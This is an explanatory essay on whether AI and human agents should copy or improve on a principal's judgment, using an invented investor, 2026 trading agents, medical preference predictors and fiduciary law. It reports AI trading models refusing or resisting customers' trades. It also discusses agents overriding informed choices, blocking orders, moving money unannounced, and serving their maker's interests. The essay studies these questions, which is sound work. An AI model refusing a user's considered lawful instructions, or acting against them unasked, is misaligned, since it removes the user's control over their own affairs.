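# Should an Agent Acting for One Person Copy That Person's Judgment or Improve on It?

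## What copying and improving mean, with one client as an example

An agent is a person or an AI system that decides or acts for someone else, called the principal. Examples include a financial adviser who invests a client's savings, a daughter who chooses a treatment for her unconscious father, and software that books its owner's flights. An agent can try to choose what the principal would have chosen or what would serve the principal better. For most tasks, the two approaches lead to the same choice. They differ when the principal has habits that work against the principal's own aims, such as selling shares in a panic or trusting a hunch too much.

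Human advisers and families have long faced this question, mostly without answering it outright, because a person can get by deciding case by case. A company that ships the same agent to millions of customers has to write down at least a default.

### AI doubles, personal agents and trading agents in 2026

Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained an AI agent on his podcast interviews, public writing and internal company messages so that it would think and write as he does. He first used it for drafts, then opened it to his more than 1,000 employees, who can try ideas on it before bringing them to him (Sarah Kessler, *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double*, The Straits Times, 7 June 2026). The chief marketing officer of the cloud storage company Wasabi sent a video avatar to present at a board meeting he could not attend.

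Allaire's double is useful only if it copies Allaire's judgment. An employee consults it to find out what Allaire will say, and an answer wiser than Allaire's would be a defect because the employee still has to deal with Allaire. The podcast host Lenny Rachitsky, by contrast, refers people who want business advice to his "Lennybot", which has about 100 conversations a day. When Kessler told it that she wanted to sell peanut brittle to children, it argued that her real customers were their parents. Few of its users would object if its advice were better than Rachitsky's own.

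Several personal agents for consumers launched in September, including Meta's Muse on the 8th. Axios, in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), describes Muse as more proactive and longer-running than typical chatbots. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it learns from conversations, reflects on what matters to its user and turns long-term goals into action plans. This description involves both copying and improving. Learning what someone is like leads toward copying their judgment. But daily habits tend to defeat long-term goals, so an agent that pursues those goals will sometimes have to go against the user's habits.

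OpenAI showed its always-on agents, called Dots, on 29 September. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *个人AI大发布时代来了，我们真的需要Muse吗？* (2026), reports that Dots come with default rules for when to act alone and when to ask for confirmation, and that users can add their own rules and read a log of what the agent did. A day earlier, the company Manus had released Cue, which gives each agent its own email address, phone number and wallet and lets it pay for things within a budget.

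A mistaken default costs the most in trading. On 27 May, the American broker Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to a separate account, where the agent can spend only what the customer has put in. Robinhood states in its disclosures that it does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit these agents, and that the customer assumes all risk for their orders. On 29 September, Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that all of the firm's roughly 29 million customers would get access to a version that needs no technical skill. More than 150,000 of them had already opened agent accounts under the technical version. In the new version, the customer picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gives it instructions in plain English, such as buying $200 of Ford stock or checking the market every morning and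 trading if certain conditions hold. Customers can cap the size of trades and require the agent to get approval before each one. Robinhood maintains that hosting the agents is not financial advice, and that a customer who takes an agent's suggestion is in much the same position as one who asks the internet or a friend.

Potter (2026), in *Who decides what an AI agent can do with your money*, reported on 5 November that clients of the Canadian firm Wealthsimple would be able to connect ChatGPT and Claude to their accounts in early 2027. Three big banks had been more cautious, blocking AI agents days earlier.

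The question soon comes up in practice. On Robinhood's second-quarter earnings call, its chief executive, Vladimir Tenev, told analysts that the models are not familiar with being used for trading, so "sometimes they'll fight you" and say that they don't really want to trade (Robinhood, 2026). He presented this as friction that the company was working to remove. He is right if the customer has a considered plan, because the agent is failing to do its job. But if the customer is about to trade on a whim, the agent's reluctance may be good advice. Telling these cases apart requires knowing something about the customer and what the agent is for.

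The company that runs the agent may also have a stake in its choices. In *Your agent, whose interests?*, Azhar (2026) points to a possible conflict of interest in Meta's Muse, because a digital butler that works well ends up standing between its user and everything the user buys. If such an agent departs from what its user would have bought, the user may find it hard to tell whether that served them or Meta. This is a reason to want the agent to copy the user's judgment, or at least to explain each departure from it.

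### The terms

Copying means choosing what the principal would choose, including any mistakes. Improving means departing from that choice to serve the principal better. For example, a man always buys the large pack of coffee because he thinks it costs less per gram, but in his shop it costs more. An agent that copies him buys the large pack, while one that improves on his judgment buys the small one.

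If someone showed the man the price labels, he might switch to the small pack. Or he might say that he doesn't care about forty cents and likes to go shopping less often, in which case the large pack suited him all along, though not for the reason he gave. A person's reflective preference is what they would want after getting the facts right and thinking the matter through. An agent can improve on someone's judgment by acting on that preference, which keeps the principal's own aims. It can also "improve" on it by substituting other aims, for instance by deciding that the man drinks too much coffee and buying him tea. Both fit the definition of improving, and much of people's suspicion of agents that know better comes from the second kind.

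Where the agent gets its knowledge also affects whether it tends to copy the user's judgment or improve on it. Azhar quotes a 1994 description of software agents by the computer scientist Pattie Maes, in which the agent learns both from its own user and from other users' agents. Learning from its own user mostly helps the agent copy. Other users' agents could help it notice that the user is overpaying for coffee, but they could equally lead it to steer the user toward what everybody else buys.

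Political theory has older terms for much the same contrast. A delegate mirrors the expressed wishes of the people represented, and a trustee uses its own judgment about their interests. Edmund Burke made the classic case for the trustee on 3 November 1774, in a speech to the electors of Bristol, who had just elected him to Parliament. He granted that their wishes should carry great weight with him, but added, in the text reproduced by the University of Chicago Press, "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". He acted against their wishes on some issues, and according to the editor's note to *Mr. Edmund Burke’s Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, this left the voters so discontented by 1780 that he could not win and withdrew from the poll.

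The pairs do not match perfectly, because a delegate follows what people have said they want, while a copy aims at what they would choose, even when they have said nothing. The terms are still useful, and researchers have since tested language models in both roles.

A digital twin is a language model that has detailed information about one real person and answers as that person would. A researcher might give a model a woman's answers to a long questionnaire about money and health, and then ask it whether she would buy a certain insurance policy. Allaire's double is similar, but uses his own words instead of a questionnaire. A twin's builder has to test how closely it matches the person. A twin is useful for improving on a person's judgment as well as for copying it, because an agent has to know what its principal would do before it can deliberately do something else and tell the principal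 that it has.

The remaining terms describe what can go wrong with a person's judgment. A bias is a tendency to err in the same direction. Someone who expects every tax return to take one evening, but spends three evenings on it every year, has a bias. Someone who guesses too high one year and too low the next is guessing badly but isn't biased. Overconfidence means believing one's knowledge or skill to be greater or more precise than it is. A driver who is certain a trip will take 30 to 35 minutes, but is wrong half the time, is overconfident. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. For example, most people mind losing a $50 note more than they enjoy finding one.

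Overconfidence is an error by definition, because the driver's belief about his arrival times doesn't match the facts. People commonly list loss aversion as a bias too, but no fact determines how much losing $50 should hurt, so whether it is a bias depends on the case.

### Maria

Maria, an invented client, is 45. Her retirement savings total $200,000, and she will begin to draw on them at 65. On her broker's form, she rated her risk tolerance "high". She is sure she can pick winning shares, and she trades often. She sells when the market falls and turns down small bets even when the odds favor her. She will not own shares in tobacco companies.

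Suppose Maria hands the account to an AI agent. Its maker could tell it to copy her judgment or to improve on it, with improvement measured by how much money she has at 65.

| What Maria does | Agent that copies her | Agent that aims for the most money at 65 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks shares and trades often | Trades often, on her hunches | Buys a broad fund and holds it, unless her record shows real skill |
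| Sells after falls | Sells | Holds |
| Turns down small favorable bets | Declines them | Accepts them |
| Owns no tobacco shares | Leaves them out | Buys them whenever they raise the expected return |

Most people would probably want the right-hand column for her share picking and the middle column for tobacco, and would hesitate over the rest, because her habits differ in kind.

Her share picking rests on a belief, that the shares she chooses will do better than the market, and the belief may be false. Her agent can look into it by comparing her returns after costs with those of a broad fund over the same years, although a few years of trades will not separate skill from luck very well. A good deal hangs on the answer. If her savings grow at 5% a year, she will have about $531,000 at 65. If frequent trading costs her one percentage point of that each year, she will have about $438,000.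 Maria wants the trades because she thinks they make money, so if they don't, stopping them gives her more of what she was after. (Perhaps she also enjoys trading. That would be a taste, and an expensive one to indulge with her only savings, but an agent could leave her a small sum to play with.)

Selling after falls is harder to classify. Suppose her $200,000 drops by a fifth, she sells at $160,000, and she buys back in only after prices have recovered. At the same 5% a year, she reaches 65 with about $425,000 instead of $531,000. Selling was a mistake if she did it because she thought a fall reliably signals further falls. But prices could have dropped by another fifth, and then selling would have saved her $32,000. She may also know all of this and sell anyway, because she can't sleep while her savings shrink and is willing to end up with less money to avoid that.

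Small bets raise the same doubt. Maria turns down a coin flip that would win her $150 on heads and lose her $100 on tails, though the bet is worth $25 to her on average and she can lose at most 0.05% of her savings. She understands the odds, but she might be wrong about how bad she would feel after losing, or she might simply dislike losing. Her refusal looks the same either way.

Maria is also hard to copy because she calls her tolerance for risk high but behaves as if it were low. An agent built from her questionnaire would invest heavily in shares and hold them through a crash, while one built from her trading record would sell. Either could fairly be called a copy of her. Allaire's double could have the same problem, because it is built from things he said and wrote, and a chief executive's interviews may not be a good guide to his decisions.

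Maria's refusal to own tobacco shares is a value. Showing her that tobacco companies have paid well wouldn't correct it, because she never thought they paid badly. An agent that bought the shares for her would have made her richer by doing something she objects to. But copying her behavior can also go against her values. Many broad funds hold tobacco companies among hundreds of others, and Maria might well buy such a fund without reading the list. A faithful copy of her behavior would buy it too, whereas an agent that understood what she cares about would read the list and find her another fund, departing from what she would have done.

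So neither "copy her" nor "improve on her" works as an instruction for Maria's whole account. An agent that copies her will more or less keep the tobacco rule, but it will also keep the costly trading. An agent that improves on her judgment will stop the trading, but it may also drop the tobacco rule unless someone has said what counts as better for her. Her agent does not yet know whether the selling and the small bets need fixing.

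Whoever builds an agent for Maria therefore has to choose a standard first, and then learn what the law requires of someone who manages her savings. Next, the builder has to make and test a copy of her judgment, to establish what the agent would be departing from. The builder can then separate her mistakes from her preferences, correct the mistakes, and check that the corrections are not just the agent's own opinions. Finally, the builder has to decide when the agent should follow her instructions, ask her, warn her or decline.

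## Choosing the standard: what the person chooses, would choose on reflection, or is better off with

An agent can aim to do what its principal has told it to do, what the principal would choose without its help, what the principal would want on reflection, or what is best for the principal, whatever the principal thinks about it. The same trade can be a success by one of these standards and a failure by another.

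### Four targets and one trade

Suppose Maria reads an article about three chip makers and tells her agent to sell $20,000 of her index fund and buy the chip makers' shares. An agent that follows instructions places the order. It doesn't need to know what Maria is like, and if the shares fall, nobody can complain that it replaced her judgment with its own. But on most days Maria gives her agent no instructions, and some of those she does give, such as "keep an eye on things while I'm away," could mean many things.

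Suppose Maria is on a long flight when the article appears. An agent that aims to do what she would have chosen predicts from her trading record that she would have bought the shares, and buys them. This copies her judgment, and it may add to her mistakes. Maria misses many articles and is often too busy to trade, so an agent that acts on every hunch she might have had will trade more than she does.

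An agent that aims at her reflective preference tries to do what she would want if she had compared her returns after costs with the index fund's. If she trades for profit and her trades have lost money, the agent leaves her holding in the fund as it is. To decide this, it has to know why she trades, and her past orders don't show that.

The remaining target is Maria's welfare, judged independently of what she wants or would want. An agent with this target needs a theory of welfare. The simplest substitute for one is how much money she will have at 65, which rules out the chip makers unless she has real skill. Hedonism, as Sumner (1996) describes it, instead holds that a person's life is going well if and only if they experience it, or its main ingredients, as agreeable or satisfying. A hedonist agent would count the fun Maria gets from trading and the sleep she loses in a crash. It would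 also have no objection to buying tobacco shares, as long as she never found out.

The further the agent's standard is from what Maria says, the more kinds of mistake the agent can correct. But it also becomes easier for the agent's maker to misjudge her, or to pass off its own interests as hers.

### What a better-informed Maria would want for her

The philosopher Peter Railton gives the best-known account of reflective preference in *Moral Realism* (1986). He starts from a person's actual wants, but he doesn't think they settle what is good for the person, since they often reflect ignorance, confusion or lack of thought. So he imagines A+, an improved version of the actual person, A. A+ has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless reasoning about how to reach his ends.

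Railton then asks what A+ would want the ordinary A to want if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances. This can differ a lot from what A+ wants for himself. For example, A+ has no use for more information because he already has all there is, but he may well want A to seek more.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves milk. He is dehydrated, which travelers often can't tell from how they feel, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how much Lonnie would dislike drinking clear fluids and what would happen to Lonnie without them, so he would want Lonnie to want the clear fluids. A person's good, in Railton's rough summary, is "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

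It matters a great deal that the advice is for Maria as she is. Maria-Plus would not panic in a crash, so she might hold only shares herself. But she knows that Maria does panic and would probably sell an all-share portfolio near the bottom. She might therefore want Maria to own a mix of investments that falls less and that Maria can bear to keep. An agent that asked only what a perfectly rational investor would do with $200,000 would give Maria a portfolio that doesn't suit her.

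Railton also separates the adviser's verdict from the facts that make it true. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the drinks available. Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to have them because of those facts, and his wanting this doesn't make them any better for Lonnie. An agent can therefore apply the account without simulating an all-knowing Maria. It can look for the facts that such a Maria would go by, such as what her trades cost, when she needs the money, and how she got through the last crash.

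The account also allows a check afterwards on whether an agent has understood a person's interests. Railton compares Lonnie with Tad, a traveler in the same state who wants clear fluids and drinks them. Both men act on their wants, but only Tad feels better. If Maria's agent has understood hers, she should on the whole be more satisfied with the results than she was before, although a rising market would also make her more satisfied.

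### When the adviser knows too much

The philosopher Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that full information may turn the adviser into someone whose opinion the original person has no reason to care about. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, gives the example of a woman who freely tells her friends about their faults. To understand how her friends feel about this, her ideal adviser has to empathize with them. But if the woman herself lacks empathy, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants her to do, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie simply because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to.

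Railton anticipated part of this, which is why he asks what A+ would want in A's place, not what A+ wants for himself. In a note, he grants that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside his own desires when judging for A. He treats this as a measurement problem. Asking people about their preferences also tends to change the preferences they express, but nobody concludes that they have none. He thinks the problem calls for caution about claims to know someone's interests.

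That reply works well for Lonnie, whose tastes wouldn't change if he learned about dehydration. It works less well when learning changes what someone cares about. Suppose that complete knowledge of markets would change Maria so that she found a rule against tobacco shares sentimental. An agent that bought the shares for that reason would be serving a hypothetical Maria rather than the real one. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu proposes to fix this by counting a person's ideals among their motives. Maria's wish not to profit from tobacco would then be part of her adviser's starting point, even if she sometimes fails to live up to it.

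Rosati also doubted that a single adviser could compare very different lives. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy because neither choice changes the eater's tastes, but someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to have. Rosati thought that an adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that it would have no stable personality with which to prefer one of them. Norlin is not fully persuaded, pointing out that she shows only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to vexing problems, not that one is impossible.

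Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, went further and called the approach unworkable. One of his worries is that an adviser who tries out many lives may judge them differently depending on the order he tries them in. Another is that someone used to ideal mental powers might see an ordinary life much as most people see life after severe brain damage, and advise the ordinary person that it isn't worth living.

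If A+ finds several sets of wants equally appealing, then several ways of living are equally good for A, and Railton sees no harm in that. He is more concerned about whether A+ would reach definite verdicts at all. He points out that people usually have a fairly clear idea of how a small change in belief would change a desire, as when Lonnie learns what milk would do to him. A large change can be a series of small ones, so there may also be definite answers about what A+ would want. This holds only if the order of the changes makes no difference, which Railton calls a big "if" and Sobel doubts.

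A builder can avoid most of this dispute by choosing a standard that requires less knowledge. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply to advisers who know everything about their options. They don't apply to an adviser who knows only as much as the person is capable of knowing, and Rosati herself writes favorably of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. An agent could hardly use the full-knowledge standard anyway. A Maria with complete knowledge would want Maria to buy whichever shares will double next year, and the agent can't know which those are.

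So the useful adviser is Maria on a calm evening, with her own trading record and its costs in front of her. She is close enough to the real Maria for her opinion to matter, and imagining her choice is less likely to produce conflicting answers. Conflicts are still possible, though. Maria might choose to hold through crashes if she first saw a chart of long-run gains, but choose safer investments if she first saw a chart of past losses. In that case she has no settled reflective preference on the question, and an agent that decides which chart she sees first would determine her answer.

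### Extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed much the same idea as the objective for an AI far more capable than people. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates the individual case with Fred, who wants a diamond and chooses box A, though you know the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A respects his decision but doesn't help him, so you work out what he would want if he knew where the diamond was, and give him box B.

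Yudkowsky's full version asks what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". This idealizes character as well as knowledge, which is more than Fred needs and again raises Rosati's worry about becoming someone else. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that "coherent" limits the AI to acting on these wishes only to the extent that most existing people, idealized in this way, would predictably want the same things.

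The proposal concerns humanity as a whole, but its limit is also useful for an agent acting for one person. The agent could correct Maria only where every reasonable way of informing her leads to the same answer. Stopping trades that lose money might pass that test, but holding through crashes might not, judging by the two charts.

### Whether a good prediction gives permission

Even if an agent knows what Maria would want on reflection, it may not be entitled to act on that, because the money is hers and she may have the right to handle it badly. Much of this debate rests on a distinction the philosopher Joel Feinberg drew in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism allows others to interfere with someone's dangerous choice only if the choice is not substantially voluntary, for instance because the person doesn't know the facts, or if they need to stop the person briefly to find out whether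 it is. Hard paternalism allows them to overrule an informed and voluntary choice for the person's own good. In the usual example, from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. Someone who grabs him isn't really acting against his will, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows the bridge is unsafe and wants to cross anyway, only a hard paternalist would keep hold of him.

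Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism. By his standard, Maria's agent may delay an order to tell her that frequent trading could leave her with $93,000 less at 65, but it may not block her trades if she understands the figure and is unconcerned. Selling in a crash is less clear, because it is hard to tell how voluntary a frightened decision at three in the morning is. Feinberg held that voluntariness comes in degrees, and that a choice needs to be more voluntary if it is riskier or harder to reverse. That would justify a longer delay for an order to sell everything than for a small order.

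The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks instead whether the interference concerns a person's means or their ends. In *Why Nudge?* (2014), he compares the correction of means to a GPS device, which takes people where they want to go by a better route. Maria's share picking is a means to a comfortable retirement, and her tobacco rule is not a means to anything. Her selling in a crash could fall on either side of the line, depending on whether she does it for her retirement or for her sleep. (Sunstein also uses "soft" and "hard" paternalism in a sense of his own, to do with how far an intervention leaves people free to go their own way, so the same label can mean different things in different books.)

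With the economist Richard Thaler, Sunstein proposed a test for such interventions in *Nudge* (2008): they should make people better off, as judged by themselves. The test doesn't specify when the person does the judging, so the agent's opinions can still affect the result. Maria may approve of an intervention on a calm Sunday, hate it during a crash, and be grateful for it a year later. Addressing this problem in a 2018 comment, Sunstein thought the test works well when people already have clear preferences and need help satisfying them, and when they recognize that they lack self-control. It gives less guidance when the intervention shapes the preference, because people may then be content with whatever they got. An agent that talks to its principal every day has many opportunities to produce this kind of contentment.

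In *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024), Sunstein nevertheless makes a case for "choice engines", AI tools that help people choose products such as cars or appliances. Buyers often lack information, and they make choices that leave their future selves worse off, for example by picking a cheap car without thinking enough about what it will cost to run. A choice engine could correct for both problems and still leave the decision to the buyer. Sunstein insists on this freedom because people care about different things, and one buyer may happily pay more for a car that is fun to drive. He also warns that the engines may be biased and that the companies behind them may serve their own interests. His argument supports an agent that recommends the index fund to Maria much more strongly than it supports one that moves her money without telling her.

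An agent that does move it might answer that Maria would have agreed if she had thought about it. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and many doubt that it is worth anything. Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Even if you would have sold me your bicycle for $100 yesterday, I can't take it today and leave $100 on the step.

Yet most people think better of a doctor who gives an unconscious man a treatment he would have agreed to than of one who gives him a treatment he would have refused. David Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), explains both reactions by separating two things that people value in autonomy. Sovereignty means having the last word on what is one's own, and non-alienation means living in line with one's own deepest commitments. The unconscious man has not exercised his sovereignty, and what he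 would have said can't change that, but it does bear on whether the treatment fits his commitments. Similarly, a good prediction can show that a trade suits Maria without showing that she authorized it.

### Two standards in medicine

Doctors and families have long had to decide such questions, because many patients can't decide for themselves. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a married 26-year-old woman whose brain was severely damaged by lack of oxygen during a cardiac arrest. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. She left no instructions, and her husband and her parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

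Under substituted judgment, whoever decides for another person should decide as that person would if able. Under best interests, they should choose what benefits the person most, judged by what a reasonable person would prefer in the circumstances. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) sets out the widely accepted order of priority. The patient's expressed wishes, ideally in a written advance directive, come first. If there are none, the surrogate uses the patient's values, earlier choices and remarks to try to work out what the patient would have wanted. The surrogate turns to best interests only if the patient was never competent or nobody knows anything about their wishes or values.

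The two standards overlap. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* that what a patient prefers is often strong evidence of what is good for them, so a surrogate who decides by the patient's best interests also has reason to find out what the patient wanted.

Funer and Hempeler give two reasons why an old advance directive should outrank a prediction that might be more accurate. The directive is direct evidence of a preference the patient actually formed, while a prediction infers one. The deeper reason, which they take from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, is that a directive is more than evidence. Buchanan and Brock argued that a competent person's informed choice is "an act of will, not the mere expression of a preference". Likewise, a man would not have made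 a will just because software could predict with 99% accuracy how he would leave his money.

### How well surrogates predict

Substituted judgment can give patients what they want only if surrogates know what that is. The main evidence is a systematic review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*. The studies it covered used similar methods. Researchers asked patients whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in hypothetical scenarios, like a coma after a major stroke, and separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. The review included 16 studies with 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers.

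Surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had picked did no better than the next of kin the law would appoint, and those who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand did no better than those who hadn't. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found similar accuracy, with a median of 71% across the results it collected. Its evidence on conversation is less discouraging. In one small study from 1994, with 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient were considerably more accurate. In another, with 60 pairs, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss values with a member of the research team were also considerably more accurate.

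Even 68% may overstate how well surrogates predict, because an accuracy figure means little without knowing how many patients gave the same answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. Surrogates predicted the answer with 96% accuracy, but 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so answering yes every time would have been more accurate. Kappa, a measure that corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.18 for this question and ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 across the study's four scenarios.

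Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a single rule that used no information about the individual patient. The rule, based on surveys of the American public, predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and does not want it otherwise. They applied it to the scenarios from the earlier studies that were detailed enough. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%, so years of living with the patient gave the surrogates no measurable advantage. Both figures are higher than the earlier 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

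Surrogates don't always try to copy the patient's judgment, either. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a national survey in which American physicians largely agreed that the patient's wishes should come before the patient's best interests, and another study in which 78% of surrogates paid more attention to the patient's well-being. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* reports that people deciding for a partner could not entirely put their own wishes aside, and suggests that some errors come from differences in how much risk each partner would accept. The same could easily happen with money, where a cautious husband who manages Maria's account may sincerely believe that she would want bonds.

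### Predicting a patient's wishes by computer

If a crude rule can predict what a patient would want as well as the family can, a better rule might predict it more accurately. The ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey many people about the treatments they would want, record characteristics such as age, sex and religion, and use the correlations to estimate what a particular patient would want. Funer and Hempeler report that Rid and Wendler imagined three possible roles for this estimate. It could inform the discussion, serve as a weak default that holds unless a surrogate objects, or serve as a strong default that holds unless there are compelling reasons to think it conflicts with the patient's values.

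Critics replied that a patient is more than a member of demographic groups. Even if most women like S would refuse tube feeding, S may have had her own reasons to want it. In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized version, P4, to meet this objection. It would be a language model trained further (fine-tuned) on text by or about the patient, which could include emails, medical records, questionnaire answers and, with permission, social media posts. Doctors and relatives could consult the resulting "digital twin" about treatment. Ideally it would also estimate how sure the patient would have been, and how the patient would have wanted others to reach the decision.

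Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that such a twin is unnecessary if the patient's messages reveal what she wanted, because people can read the messages. If they don't, the model will still answer, using patterns from its general training. That answer may even sound like her, and the family can't tell it from one based on her messages. Fine-tuning also strips out context, such as whether she was joking, whom she was talking to and how long ago. Marchegiani prefers software that searches the patient's records and shows relevant statements word for word, with date and source.

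The dilemma leaves out a common case, in which the evidence about a person is suggestive but not decisive. Two hundred remarks about independence, hospitals and her grandmother's last years might support a good guess about S, even though none of them mentions a feeding tube. A model might combine them better than a distressed family reading printouts. But Marchegiani is right that a twin's answer is hard to trust if nobody can trace its source, and the same would be true of an agent that told Maria "you would have sold".

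In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to many critics. Some doubt that the technology will be accurate enough. The paper replies that this has to be tested by experiment, and that the fair comparison is with human surrogates, who are often wrong. It cites an early prototype, built by other researchers with different machine-learning methods, that reached a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%. That is within the typical range for surrogates, though after the stroke study we would also want to know what a fixed rule would have scored on the same questions. Other critics say that a machine can't understand a patient's reasons. The paper replies that a surrogate who knows that a grandfather refused a treatment, but not why, still knows something useful. It also recommends that people decide in advance whether to have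 a twin and what data it may use.

Schwan, a critic of P4, asked whether it should predict the choice the patient would actually make or the one that best fits the patient's values. Earp and colleagues favor the patient's values, because they don't want to reproduce decisions that come from irrational fear, weakness of will or a passing mood. For example, they think doctors should not withhold intravenous drugs from an incapacitated patient who had always refused them out of a morbid fear of needles. The best-known proposal for a medical digital twin therefore aims at something close to Railton's target rather than at copying the patient's actual choices.

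This creates a problem for testing. Earp and colleagues would validate a predictor by asking competent people what they would choose in hypothetical scenarios and comparing their answers with the predictions. But someone terrified of needles may well refuse the drip, and a predictor that discounted the fear would then be marked wrong. The test therefore favors copying the person's judgment, even though the stated aim is to improve on it. A high score would show that the predictor can tell doctors what the patient would say, but not whether they should act on it in cases like this one.

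### What carries over to Maria

The medical case for prediction depends on the patient being unable to say what she wants. Since nobody can ask S, a careful estimate of what she would say is the nearest thing to her own word, and it at least keeps her relatives' tastes from deciding the matter. Maria can answer her phone, so an agent that predicts her answer instead of asking her is using the second-best method when the best one is available. The reason for copying her judgment is therefore weaker than it is for S. It is strongest when Maria can't be reached and a decision can't wait.

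Maria's agent could adapt the order of standards that medicine uses. Within the law, the agent follows any instruction she gives knowing the facts, even one that costs her money. Where she has given no instruction, it aims for what she would want if she calmly reviewed her own record, and it treats its prediction of what she would choose as evidence of that. It relies on general views about what is good for a 45-year-old saver only when it knows nothing about Maria that bears on the question.

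The person can also choose the standard herself. Refolo and colleagues cite a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% said they would want a preference predictor to play a part if an accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% said they would not. A patient who signs up for a predictor has agreed to the method, so its use no longer rests on hypothetical consent alone. Maria could also tell her agent how to decide when she hasn't said what she wants. If she asks it to copy her judgment, including her hunches, the agent follows her instructions by copying her.

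## What the law asks of someone who acts for another

If Maria asked a friend to trade her savings on her hunches, the friend could do it. A licensed adviser who recommended the same trades might break the law, because financial regulation makes advisers, not clients, responsible for judging whether advice is suitable. An AI agent could be in either position, depending on who runs it and whether regulators treat what it does as advice.

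### Authority, instructions and loyalty

The law of agency covers people who act for someone else with that person's consent, from estate agents to employees. American courts often consult a summary of it, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. An agent has to stay within the authority given by the person they act for, called the principal, and follow the principal's lawful instructions.

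Instructions rarely cover every case, so the agent also has to interpret them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers in the United States, cites the Restatement's test in a note in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019). Under that test, an agent's authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands what the principal has communicated and is trying to achieve.

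Agency law requires an agent to follow its principal's instructions, not to copy the principal's habits. Suppose Maria tells her agent to "keep an eye on things while I'm away", and the market falls by 10%. Her trading record suggests that she would sell, but her instruction doesn't clearly authorize selling everything, so a reasonable agent would try to call her first. The agent can use its prediction of what she would do to interpret an instruction, but not as a substitute for one. If she had written "sell if the market drops 10%", the agent would have to sell, even if it thought this was a mistake. It could argue with her or resign, but it couldn't quietly keep the shares.

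The duty of loyalty requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit, not its own. A principal can consent to a particular conflict of interest, for instance by letting a broker sell bonds to her from its own inventory. But according to a passage of the Restatement that the SEC quotes, a sweeping release signed in advance is unlikely to be enforceable, because the principal can't foresee how the agent might exploit it. If Maria's agent owes her this duty, a line in the terms of service accepting "any purchase the agent makes" probably wouldn't allow the agent to favor its maker's products.

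### The financial rules in late 2026

American rules differ for investment advisers and brokers. An investment adviser is a fiduciary, someone legally bound to act with loyalty and care in another's interest. The SEC, quoting the legal scholar Arthur Laby, says the adviser has "to adopt the principal's goals, objectives, or ends". The duty of care requires advice in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives. (In medicine, by contrast, best interests are only a fallback.) Under the duty of loyalty, the adviser must remove conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent, but disclosure doesn't excuse bad advice.

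A client and adviser can agree to limit the service, for example to a single financial plan with no monitoring afterwards, but the client can't waive the fiduciary duty itself, however sophisticated she is. The SEC applies the same rules to robo-advisers, which give investment advice through software.

Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI), which took effect in June 2020, sets a best-interest standard for brokers who recommend a trade, a strategy or a type of account to a retail customer. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves, explains the rule in *SEC Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI)*. FINRA lists enforcement cases under Reg BI as recent as July 2026, and several of the SEC's own cases concern excessive trading.

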